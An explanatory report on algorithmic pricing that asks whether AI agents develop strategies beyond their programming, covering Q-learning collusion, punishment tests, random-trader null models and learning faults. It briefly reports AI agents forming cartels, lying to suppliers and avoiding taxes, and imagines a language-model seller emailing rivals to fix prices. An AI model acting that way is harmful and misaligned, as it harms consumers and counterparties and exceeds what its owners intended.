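# Whether AI agents develop strategies beyond their programmed behaviour in economic environments

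## What would count as a strategy nobody programmed

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a result, such as profit, that its designers score it on or tell it to pursue. Economists and computer scientists study how such agents behave in simulated markets, and companies use them in real ones. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that algorithms already drive pricing on digital platforms. Some agents have held prices high, avoided taxes, formed cartels or lied to suppliers, although nobody programmed them to. Such an agent may have developed its own strategy, but the rules of the market or a fault in how the agent learns can produce the same behaviour without one. Sometimes the behaviour was already in the prompt or the training data.

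The difference matters in competition policy. Economists define the competitive price as the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, and they call any higher price supracompetitive. A supracompetitive price can have an innocent cause. It is collusive if sellers hold it up by agreement, or because each expects the others to punish a cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) distinguish high prices alone, which may be an artefact of the software, from high prices that sellers defend by retaliation, which are a cartel.

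### Policies and strategies

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation that could arise, including those that never do. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) define a pricing agent's strategy as a rule that gives the probability of charging each possible price next, based on the state of the market and the prices the firms charged in the previous round. Machine learning researchers call this a policy.

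Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because a strategy is a complete plan, with a choice for every possible situation. In the pricing game that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso study, two sellers each choose from 15 prices, and each remembers both prices from the round before. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so a strategy is a list of 225 choices. If the sellers settle on one pair of prices and never change them, someone watching the market from then on sees only one choice from each seller's list. The observer can't see how the sellers would respond to a price cut, because those responses are among the other 224.

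The formal definition of a strategy is also broad. Any complete plan counts, even "charge 8 whatever happens". Every pricing program has a strategy in this sense, so there is little point in asking whether an agent has one. Researchers have to name a specific strategy, such as punishing price cuts, and look for evidence of it.

### How a Q-learning seller gets its policy

Many of the agents in this field learn by a method from around 1990, Q-learning. The seller keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation and a price. The number estimates how much profit the seller will make in the long run if it charges that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. After every round the seller revises one entry:

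new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the seller chose, r is the profit it earned in the round, and s′ is the situation that followed. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for that new situation. The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much a unit of profit next round is worth this round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

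In a market where both firms charged 8 last round, a seller tries 7, a move it had estimated to be worth 100. It earns 12, and the best entry in its table for the new situation (own price 7, rival's price 8) is 110. Adding the profit to the discounted value of that entry gives 12 + 0.95 × 110 = 116.5, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 116.5, or about 102.5. Undercutting now looks slightly better than before. But if the rival tends to respond to such cuts with low prices, the seller's later profits are poor, and the best entry for the new situation falls, say to 90. The next time the seller undercuts and earns 12, the same sum is only 97.5, and the estimate for undercutting falls. The seller's table can come to reflect retaliation in this way even though no line of code mentions it.

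Most of the time the seller charges the price with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks one at random to learn about prices it has neglected, and the share of random picks shrinks towards zero as training goes on. This exploration matters because an entry changes only when the seller takes that action in that situation. Chica and colleagues prove that sellers starting from a table of zeros may, by chance, all charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. Because they never undercut, they never learn that undercutting is profitable, and they stay at the high price permanently. The same proof applies to the competitive price, so chance decides which price the sellers get stuck at, and no threat keeps them there.

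### How a language-model agent gets its policy

A language-model agent is a large language model with a goal stated in words, a memory and tools such as email, payments or price setting. It has a much longer training history than a Q-learner. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a neural network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Hadfield and Koh describe three methods for the further training that follows. One rewards the model for answers human evaluators are likely to score highly, another rewards answers that follow a set of written principles, and a third optimises the network for whatever reward the designer specifies.

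Whoever deploys the model then adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user generally does not see, and connects the tools. The agent works in a loop. Software gives the model its instructions, its notes and the latest events, and the model writes a reply. The software turns that reply into an action, such as changing a product's price or emailing a supplier, and gives the model the result. The text given to the network changes as the agent works, but the network itself usually stays fixed.

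A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets, but Hadfield and Koh note that a language model has been trained on economics textbooks, articles and accounts of how people behave in economic life. When a language model uses a shrewd strategy in a market, it may be reproducing one from its training text.

### Five senses of "programmed"

People who disagree about whether a behaviour went beyond an agent's programming often mean different things by "programming". The word can refer to explicit instructions in the code, the actions the designers made available, the objective they set, the prompt, or the training data. The same behaviour can go beyond some of these and stay within others.

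| Sense of "programmed" | A Q-learning seller answers price cuts with low prices | A language-model seller emails its rivals to propose a minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Beyond them: the code contains only the update formula | Beyond them |
| Available actions | Inside: low prices are on the list | Inside: email is one of its tools |
| Objective | Profit, with no word on punishment | Profit, with no word on cartels |
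| Prompt | It has none | Beyond it, if the prompt only mentions making money |
| Training data | No text at all, only its own rounds of play | Almost certainly inside: cartels are a textbook topic |

No agent can go beyond the actions available to it. Whether it has gone beyond its objective is harder to judge, because designers never specify the objective completely. Hadfield and Koh compare the objective to a contract, which can never cover every contingency, and conclude that even when an AI agent is plainly optimising, nobody can be sure what it is optimising. For example, a selling agent told to maximise profit might form a cartel, which its owner probably did not intend but which the instruction allowed. Whether designers wanted a strategy and whether they built it in are therefore separate questions that need separate evidence.

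### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The oldest argument that machines cannot have strategies of their own comes from Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, any strategy a program uses comes from its programmer.

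Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied to Lovelace's objection that her evidence did not encourage her to credit machines with originality, but did not show that they lacked it. He answered the claim that a machine never does anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He rejected the claim that machines never surprise anyone, because they often surprised him, largely when he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once.

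Turing's best reply concerns machines that learn. Their teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it seemed strange to him to say that such a machine does only what we know how to order. He also explained how a machine's rules can change when they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. The rules that change in learning are of a lesser kind than the fixed ones, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Q-learning fits the description well, because the update formula stays the same while the table that determines the prices keeps changing.

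Turing's point about learning machines seems right, and it answers Lovelace's general objection that machines cannot originate anything. It does not help much with particular cases, because a programmer can be as unaware of a bug as of a strategy. His remark about the planted seed also implies that if teaching disqualifies a machine's work from being new, it disqualifies nearly everyone's. Researchers can test whether a strategy is new only after stating what they are comparing it with.

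### Emergence, with and without an observer

Philosophers and researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and robots, have tried to give a better answer using the idea of emergence. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions, but only by running a simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, one can discover this only by running the simulation.

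Bedau insists that his definition concerns which derivations exist, not what people happen to know. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection, from the philosopher Jessica Wilson among others, that a definition based on what one cannot derive can only be about knowledge. This dispute hardly matters for agents in markets, because weak emergence is too broad to distinguish strategies from other behaviour. The R pentomino qualifies as weakly emergent though it has no goal or plan, and Bedau himself says that weak emergence seems rampant in all complex systems. A supracompetitive price that nobody could have foreseen from the code may well be weakly emergent, whether the sellers were threatening one another or had merely got stuck at that price.

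*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposes a test for emergence that includes the observer. The test is modelled on Turing's test for intelligence and has three clauses. The design clause requires that someone has built the system by describing local interactions in one language. The observation clause requires that someone who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language. The surprise clause requires that this observer is surprised because the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to them.

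Ronald and colleagues applied the test to four cases. Simulated wasps, which build realistic nests using a lookup table of brick positions, passed. So did an artificial ant that follows two rules about black and white squares and, after thousands of moves, starts to lay down an endless regular "highway". A wall-following robot failed, because anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can deduce that it will follow walls. Simulated birds that flock by three steering rules had counted as a clear case in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues thought one could argue that they no longer passed, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar and the flocking no longer surprised people.

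The test does not suit this report's purposes because its result depends on what observers already know. The program behind the birds stayed the same between 1987 and 1999, but its audience changed. Similarly, a pair of colluding pricing algorithms could pass the test before economists published on the subject and fail it afterwards with identical code. The test is also too easy for trained models to pass. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) call neural networks that classify images emergent because an observer who knows every connection still cannot fully explain or predict the output without exact computation. By that standard, almost anything a language model writes is emergent, including its mistakes.

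Two parts of the test are worth keeping. First, words like "punishes" and "colludes" belong to the language of observation, so a researcher who uses them should explain what they correspond to in the code, the table or the network. Second, Ronald and colleagues suggest that experimenters might write down what they expect before they look, which replaces a feeling with a prediction that others can check.

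### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks at why a system behaves as it does, not at whether its behaviour is surprising. It proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price for profit meets this test, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but only by accident, and it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

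In their small example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. The test is to move the cheese so that it is usually on the left and give the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse switches sides, the cheese was the reason for its choice.

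Kenton and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of the proposal. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with the engineers who would have designed it differently is one. A learned policy usually doesn't adapt either. Its table is frozen after training and keeps giving the same answers even in a world where they no longer make sense. The training process would have produced a different table in that world, so it passes the test, while the finished seller generally does not. This is stricter than the ordinary use of "agent", which includes a frozen table that sets prices, but it sensibly credits training with finding the strategy that the seller carries out. Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to a written description of a change. A model that reads that its customers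 have stopped comparing prices may raise its price at once, without retraining.

Kenton and colleagues also distinguish between changing the world before the policy forms, when the system can still adapt, and changing it afterwards, when it cannot. An experimenter can find out what the policy contains by changing the world afterwards, but must change it beforehand and train the system again to find out whether the policy exists because of its effects.

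### Three questions for any case

Put together, these proposals leave three questions that someone can answer by experiment.

To test whether a result depends on a strategy, researchers build a null model, a simple agent that cannot have that strategy, and put it in the same market. The classic choice is a trader that bids at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used 1,024 pairs of sellers with random numbers in their tables, and put them through the same tests as the trained sellers. If the null model reproduces the result, the real agent may still have the strategy, but the result is no longer evidence for it.

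One test of whether a behaviour reflects a strategy is whether it changes as the strategy would when circumstances change. The usual method is a deviation test, in which researchers force one agent off its normal behaviour and record how it and the others respond. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) overrides the price of one of two trained algorithms for a single period and averages the responses over 80 repetitions. Prices dip and then climb back. Earlier studies had interpreted that pattern as punishment, but the algorithms may have learned only to drift back to their usual price after any shock.

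Forcing a price rise instead of a cut helps to separate the two readings, because a seller that punishes only cuts has no reason to react to a rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to raise its price, and in 960 of 1,024 pairs the rival lowered its own price, much as it did after a cut. They grant that a rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price, so this result alone does not rule out punishment. Finding a punishment is not enough either, because it may be too weak to deter a price cut. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports reward and punishment this weak in about a fifth of the simulations in which a cut was profitable.

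One test is whether the behaviour is absent from a stated baseline, which may be the agent's code, its prompt, its training data or human practice. Nearly everything a trained agent does is new compared with its code alone, but perhaps nothing is new compared with everything people have ever done in markets. The test is easy to apply to a Q-learner, because the code is short and there is no training text. It is hard to apply to a language model, because outsiders can rarely search the training data and the model can combine familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way.

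The answers to these three questions are independent. A punishment rule that an engineer wrote will do well on the first two but fail the third because it is not new, while a random glitch may be entirely new and still fail the first two.

### Three sellers with the same record

Three hypothetical towns have two sellers each. The competitive price in every town is 5, and everyone charges 8. In the first town, one seller, Fixed, charges 8 whatever happens. In the second, Copier charges whatever its rival charged in the previous round. In the third, Punisher charges 8 unless its rival's last price was below 8, in which case it charges 5 for one round. The Q-learning algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) settled on a rule of this kind, which answers a deviation with one period at the competitive price. As long as their rivals stay at 8, all three sellers charge 8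 every round. Fixed serves as a null model. It cannot punish anyone, and its record matches Punisher's, so the record is no evidence of punishment.

Now someone takes control of the rivals and makes each charge 6 in round 2 and 8 in every other round. In a separate trial, the rivals charge 9 in round 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, forced cut | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
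| Fixed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copier | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Punisher | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Rival, forced rise | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copier | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Punisher | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The price cut immediately distinguishes Fixed from Copier and Punisher, which both lower their prices and then raise them again. If the experimenter had cut the rival's price to 5 instead of 6, Copier's and Punisher's responses would have been identical. It takes the forced price rise to tell them apart, because Copier follows its rival up while Punisher keeps its price unchanged.

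Profits alone would not have settled the question, because Copier can deter a price cut as Punisher does, although its rule has no special response to cuts. Suppose a rival earns 12 a round when both sellers charge 8, and 18 in the round in which it cuts to 6. Against Fixed, it gains 6 and loses nothing. Against Copier, it gains the same 6, but in the next round it charges 8 while Copier charges 6, and it earns, say, 5. That loss of 7 is worth 6.65 at a discount factor of 0.95, so the cut is narrowly unprofitable. Against Punisher, the rival earns perhaps 2 in the next round, a loss of 10, which is worth 9.5 after discounting.

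Whether Punisher's rule is one that nobody programmed depends on where it came from. If an engineer typed it in, it was programmed. If Q-learning filled in the table, the rule is absent from the code and there was no text to copy it from. If Punisher is a language model told only to make money, the rule is absent from its prompt, but economists have written for decades about sellers that punish price cuts, and its training data very likely included that work. In the Q-learning case, a researcher could also retrain the seller from an empty table in a market where customers don't compare prices, so undercutting wins nobody over. If the punishments disappear, the seller had learned them because of their effect on the rival.

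## Traders that reach market outcomes without any strategy

The best-known null model in economics began as a teaching exercise. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, where students wrote programs that traded against one another. The students wanted to compete with a program by their teacher, so Shyam Sunder and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code that picked prices at random. When twelve copies of it traded with one another, they captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade. The students had done no better when they traded in person. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake and found many bugs, but none changed the result, which they published in 1993.

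### How random traders find the right partners

The market is a double auction, which stock exchanges also use. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller has a private cost. At any time, a buyer can post a bid above the current highest bid, or a seller can post an ask below the current lowest ask. When a bid equals or exceeds an ask, the two traders exchange one unit at the price of whichever was posted first. The remaining bids and asks then lapse and bidding starts again. The benchmark is the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people in such markets reach this price quickly, although none of them knows the others' values or costs.

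Gode and Sunder built two kinds of random trader. Unconstrained traders picked any price up to 200 with equal probability. Constrained buyers picked a price between zero and their own value, and constrained sellers picked one between their own cost and 200, so neither could trade at a loss. Neither kind of trader had any memory, learned or tried to maximise profit. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports averages of 78.3% for the unconstrained traders, 98.7% for the constrained ones and 97.6% for people.

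A small market from Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, helps to explain these numbers. Five buyers, who want one unit each, value it at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Five sellers, with one unit each, have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. At any price between 5 and 6, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell. If those six trade, the total gain is (10 + 8 + 6) − (1 + 3 + 5) = 15, the most this market can produce. Suppose the traders pick prices at random between 0 and 11 but never accept a loss. A session might go like this:

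| Trade | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 6.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The gains add up to 15, so the session is 100% efficient even though the first two prices were far from equilibrium. A price only divides the gain between a buyer and a seller, so the total depends only on who trades. If the buyer with a value of 4 gets a unit instead of the buyer with a value of 6, the total drops to 13, or 87% of the maximum.

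The table also shows why prices tend to approach equilibrium by the end of a session. After two trades, the remaining buyers have values of 6, 4 and 2, and the remaining sellers have costs of 9, 7 and 5. Only the buyer with a value of 6 and the seller with a cost of 5 can still trade without a loss, so their price must be between 5 and 6.

Refusing losses isn't enough to produce this result. Tubaro points out that the buyers could pair off with the sellers in order, a value of 10 with a cost of 9, 8 with 7 and so on. Each pair would avoid a loss but gain only 1, for a total of 5 and an efficiency of 33%. The auction makes such pairings unlikely because the buyer with the highest value tends to bid highest and the seller with the lowest cost tends to ask least. A random bid from the buyer with a value of 10 crosses a random ask from the seller with a cost of 1 about 40% of the time, but crosses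 one from the seller with a cost of 9 only 2.5% of the time. Unconstrained traders aren't sorted this way, and given enough time all ten of them trade. Whoever trades with whom, the total gain is then 30 − 25 = 5.

Sunder calculated how much individual market rules contribute to efficiency. With no price system, expected efficiency can be as low as zero. If traders must honour their offers and the best offers have priority, it cannot fall below 75%, and letting sellers as well as buyers post prices raises the minimum to 81%. The efficiency that economists used to credit to clever trading therefore comes largely from the auction's rules.

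### Where random traders fall short

Gode and Sunder described the no-loss rule as market discipline because an exchange has to make traders settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that an exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, since it can't observe that value. The rule is therefore part of the trader's behaviour, and a trader who turns down every loss is already pursuing its own interest in a weak sense. Tubaro largely agrees. The objection seems right, and Gode and Sunder's own figures support it, since efficiency drops by 20 percentage points without the rule. High efficiency is evidence that traders avoid losses, but not that they plan or learn.

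Gjerstad and Shachat also argue that the random traders' prices do not converge. In their simulations, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. The range of prices may narrow towards the end of a period, but the traders have no memory, so the narrowing does not carry over to the next one. With a program that used past offers to estimate which prices others would accept, and chose its own offers accordingly, the figure was 1.74.

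Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found a more basic limit, that the average price among random traders can differ greatly from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. The difference can be calculated in advance. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains that trades happen only where the range of bids overlaps the range of asks, so the average price is close to equilibrium only if the overlap is symmetric around it. The overlap is symmetric in Tubaro's market because the values and costs mirror each other around 5.50.

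Suppose instead that all five sellers have a cost of 5. Three buyers will pay that much, so two sellers are left over and the equilibrium price is 5. No seller can go below 5, so prices can only err upward, and the average price is above equilibrium. A seller that could learn might cut its price after failing to sell, but a random seller doesn't respond to failed sales. Cliff and Bruten's alternative, the "zero-intelligence-plus" trader, aims for a profit margin and adjusts it after seeing the latest bids, asks and trades. This small amount of learning brought prices much closer to those of human traders.

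These failures make random traders more useful as a null model. Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012) explains that if an effect does not appear among traders without a strategy, the market's rules alone cannot have caused it. Duffy describes an experiment in which Brewer and colleagues replaced every unit as soon as it was traded, so that the range of possible prices never narrowed. Random traders' prices then did not tend to converge, but people still found an equilibrium. Reaching equilibrium in Brewer's market is therefore evidence of at least some adaptation, although it is no evidence of strategy in Gode and Sunder's market.

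### Two learners that cannot threaten each other

Random traders do not learn, so they cannot show whether learning alone might produce high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners with no memory of anyone's past actions. Such a learner has one estimate for each action, rather than one for each action in each situation, so it cannot plan to respond to a rival's price cut with its own.

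The learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. For sellers, cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting. In Banchio and Mantegazza's version, each player has $2 and can invest it in a common pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. If g is 1.8, each player earns $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, that player earns $1.80 and the other earns $3.80. Each player therefore earns $0.20 more by not investing, whatever the other does.

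In simulations, two Q-learners that chose at random in 10% of rounds learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular spells of defection. The following example shows how this happens, using a learning rate of 0.05 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, learners that count only the current round's payoff. Learner A has recently tried defecting a few times against a cooperating rival, so its estimate for defecting has just overtaken its estimate for cooperating.

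| | A's choice and payoff | B's choice and payoff | A's estimates: cooperate / defect | B's estimates: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.51 / 3.52 | 3.51 / 3.47 |
| Round 1 | Defects, 3.80 | Cooperates, 1.80 | 3.51 / 3.53 | 3.42 / 3.47 |
| Round 2 | Defects, 2.00 | Defects, 2.00 | 3.51 / 3.46 | 3.42 / 3.40 |
| Round 3 | Cooperates, 3.60 | Cooperates, 3.60 | 3.51 / 3.46 | 3.43 / 3.40 |

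In round 1, A defects and B earns only 1.80, which pulls B's estimate for cooperating below its estimate for defecting, so B defects in round 2. Both now earn 2, and their estimates for defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating don't change, because neither learner cooperated. Those estimates still mostly reflect rounds in which the other player was cooperating, and they are now higher than the estimates for defecting. Both learners cooperate again in round 3 and earn 3.60, which seems to confirm the choice.

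Each learner mistakenly compares the payoff from cooperating when the other player cooperates with the payoff from defecting when the other player defects. Neither mistake would last long alone, but the two arise together because each payoff depends on both players' choices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Simulated stock traders can make a related shared error.

An observer who saw only the choices could easily mistake round 2 for retaliation and round 3 for a truce. B's defection costs A money, but B was reacting to its own poor payoff and has no record of what A did. A deviation test would distinguish this reaction from punishment if the experimenter froze both tables first. A frozen seller with no memory would behave like Fixed in the three-town example, while one that had learned to punish would still respond to the deviation.

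Banchio and Mantegazza also derive the conditions for coupling, using a continuous-time approximation and two learners with identical starting estimates. Cooperation can last if the share of random choices is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), although some starting estimates still lead to defection. At g = 1.8 the threshold is 0.67, so learners that chose at random half the time could keep cooperating. At g = 1.1 it is just under 0.10. This fits the simulations, where learners with 10% random choices defected at low values of g.

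### Learning from prices nobody charged

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that update their estimates for every action at the same speed end up avoiding dominated actions, meaning those that always earn less than some alternative. This is what we would expect if outdated estimates cause the problem. One way to equalize the speeds is to tell the learner after each round what its other actions would have earned. In the example, both players would then learn that defecting earns 0.20 more than cooperating in every round, whatever the other does, and they would stop cooperating.

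John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already studied this kind of feedback in simulated price competition in 2022. Their sellers could settle on identical prices above the competitive level, even though those prices were dominated. Prices also depended on whether the sellers received information about the demand curve, which let them work out what they would have earned at other prices. This information matters because it removes the link between the sellers' errors and restores competition, as Banchio and Mantegazza proved.

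This is strong evidence that the high prices come from a fault in the learning process. The feedback changes neither the payoffs nor the available prices. If a threat of retaliation had been holding the price up, agents would still have had a reason not to undercut after learning how much a single round of it would earn. The high price was not written into the code, but it is not a strategy for deterring undercutting either.

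### Sellers that do not know they have a rival

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) simplifies the learner further by using bandit algorithms, a standard family of methods for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Each seller records its average profit at a high price and at a low one, and has no information about the other seller, not even that it exists. Small online shops may well set prices in a similar way. The sellers again play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the outcome depends on how each algorithm explores.

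- Two identical deterministic algorithms always reach the high price. An example is the upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus to the estimate of any option it has seldom tried and then picks the highest total.
- Algorithms that explore at random but less and less over time sometimes reach it. Chance decides, as it did for the sellers of Chica and colleagues.
- Algorithms that keep exploring at random never stay there in the long run. This group includes the common method of choosing at random in a fixed share of rounds.

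Two identical programs that start with the same information and contain no randomness make the same choice in every round. Each therefore observes only the profit when both charge a high price and the profit when both charge a low one. The first is larger, so both adopt the high price. They never encounter the case where one seller gains by undercutting the other, which is what makes the game competitive.

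Douglas and colleagues use the term synchronicity for how often the other seller's choice matches one's own. Suppose each seller earns 0.6 when both prices are high and 0.3 when both are low, while a lone undercutter earns 1 and its rival earns nothing. If the choices match in a share s of rounds regardless of which price the seller picks, the high price earns 0.6s on average and the low price earns 0.3s + (1 − s). The high price looks better once s exceeds 1/1.3, or about 77%. Sellers can reach that level by using the same software or by coincidence.

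Douglas and colleagues find that the high price can persist even if the sellers break ties differently or at random. Firms also have little reason to choose the safe algorithms, which never stop exploring and so lose money on prices already known to be poor. The other two groups approach the best possible result for a seller facing no competitor, so a firm that picked its pricing software on performance alone could end up with the kind that reaches high prices.

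The result for constant exploration seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that learners exploring at a fixed rate still cooperated. The results probably differ because the learners update their estimates differently. The bandits average all their past results for each price, so a new trial changes the estimate more when the price has rarely been used. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners give every new result the same 5% weight, so their estimates for rarely used actions stay out of date for longer.

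### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, show that high prices are impossible in the long run when every seller uses an algorithm from a broad class called domination-avoiding learners. They define a price as empirically dominated if some other price would have earned strictly more in nearly every round so far. A domination-avoiding learner almost never uses such prices over time.

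Suppose two identical sellers have a unit cost of 1 and can charge any price from 1.00 to 3.00 in steps of 0.10. Customers never leave the market, and they shift gradually towards the cheaper seller according to the logit formula, a common model of demand. With a price sensitivity of 2, the competitive price is 1 + 2/2 = 2. Against a rival that charges 3.00, a seller earns 1.00 at 3.00 and 1.04 at 2.90 in a market of size one. A price of 2.90 also earns more than 3.00 against every other price the rival can charge, so both sellers eventually drop 3.00. Then 2.80 earns more than 2.90 against every remaining price, so they drop 2.90 too. The same process removes very low prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that the remaining prices lie within two steps of the competitive price, here between 1.80 and 2.20, and that the sellers charge such prices in a share of rounds that approaches 100%.

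The proof assumes two domination-avoiding sellers with the same costs and equally good products, logit demand, and a finite list of prices that extends above and below the competitive price. The theorem does not establish how long the process takes. Several standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Some algorithms guarantee that a seller will do nearly as well on average as it would have done with the best single price. This guarantee is not sufficient, and Nisan and Zerah show that learners can have it and still reach arbitrarily high prices in a market that customers cannot leave.

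In markets that fit the theorem's assumptions, a price can stay above the competitive level only if at least one seller keeps using prices that almost always earn less than an alternative. That seller may fail to detect that the alternative earns more, as the coupled Q-learners and the synchronised bandits do. Or it may be giving up profit now to earn more later, which a domination-avoiding learner cannot do.

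The second explanation requires the seller to have both memory and foresight. A seller with foresight gives weight to the profits that follow from the situation its own price creates. Memory alone is not enough, because Nisan and Zerah prove that if a domination-avoiding algorithm runs separately for each of a finite number of situations, such as each pair of past prices, the combination is still domination-avoiding. Q-learners that remember past prices have both memory and foresight, so they can learn that undercutting leads to a later price war.

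## Q-learning sellers that keep prices above the competitive level

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave Q-learning sellers memory and foresight, and let pairs of them compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. Prices ended up well above the competitive level. Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but Calvano and colleagues suspected that some of those sellers had failed to learn. So they tested what happened when one seller undercut the other, and concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. Other researchers have since reproduced the high prices and the response to cuts, but they disagree about whether the response is a punishment.

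### The market and the profit gain

Two firms sell similar products, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and a is the quality of each product, which is 2 for both. The number μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers. Customers switch more readily to the cheaper product when μ is smaller. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit is (p − 1) × q. If both firms charge 1.78, for example, e^(0.22/0.25) is 2.41, so each sells 2.41/5.82 = 0.414 and earns 0.78 × 0.414 = 0.323.

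In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) report that each firm in this market earns 0.223 at the competitive price of 1.473. At the monopoly price of 1.925, which maximises the firms' joint profit, each earns 0.3375, or 51% more. Each seller chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and has a one-round memory, so its table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later copied the prices, the memory length and both of these rates.

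In the main experiment, the share of random choices in round t is e^(−0.000004t), which is 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Through random choices alone, a seller visits each entry in its Q-table about 20 times. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds. Sessions took between about 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on the amount of exploration. Even at a few minutes per round, that would be several years.

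Calvano and colleagues report the profit gain, which is the sellers' average profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. For two sellers charging 1.78, it is (0.323 − 0.223)/(0.3375 − 0.223), or about 87%. The average over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates. The two sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions, on different constant prices in 37%, and on a repeating cycle of prices in the rest.

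The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The biggest obstacle to high prices was a rival that entered and left the market at random. Calvano and colleagues report that with such a rival, the profit gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

### Sellers without memory or foresight

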